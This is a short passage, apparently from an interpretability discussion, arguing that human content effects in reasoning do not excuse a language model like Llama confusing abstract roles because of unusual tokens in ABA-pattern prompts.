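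The comparison with people is limited because a person might represent the form of an argument perfectly well and then let a belief about the conclusion override it. The content effect would then not be evidence about how the person represents roles. The random tokens in the ABA prompts also give a model nothing to believe or disbelieve, so the token information in Llama's heads is not a content effect. Human content effects are a good reason not to expect a network's behaviour to be perfectly invariant, but they don't justify overlooking errors in which a network confuses one role with another because a token is unusual.
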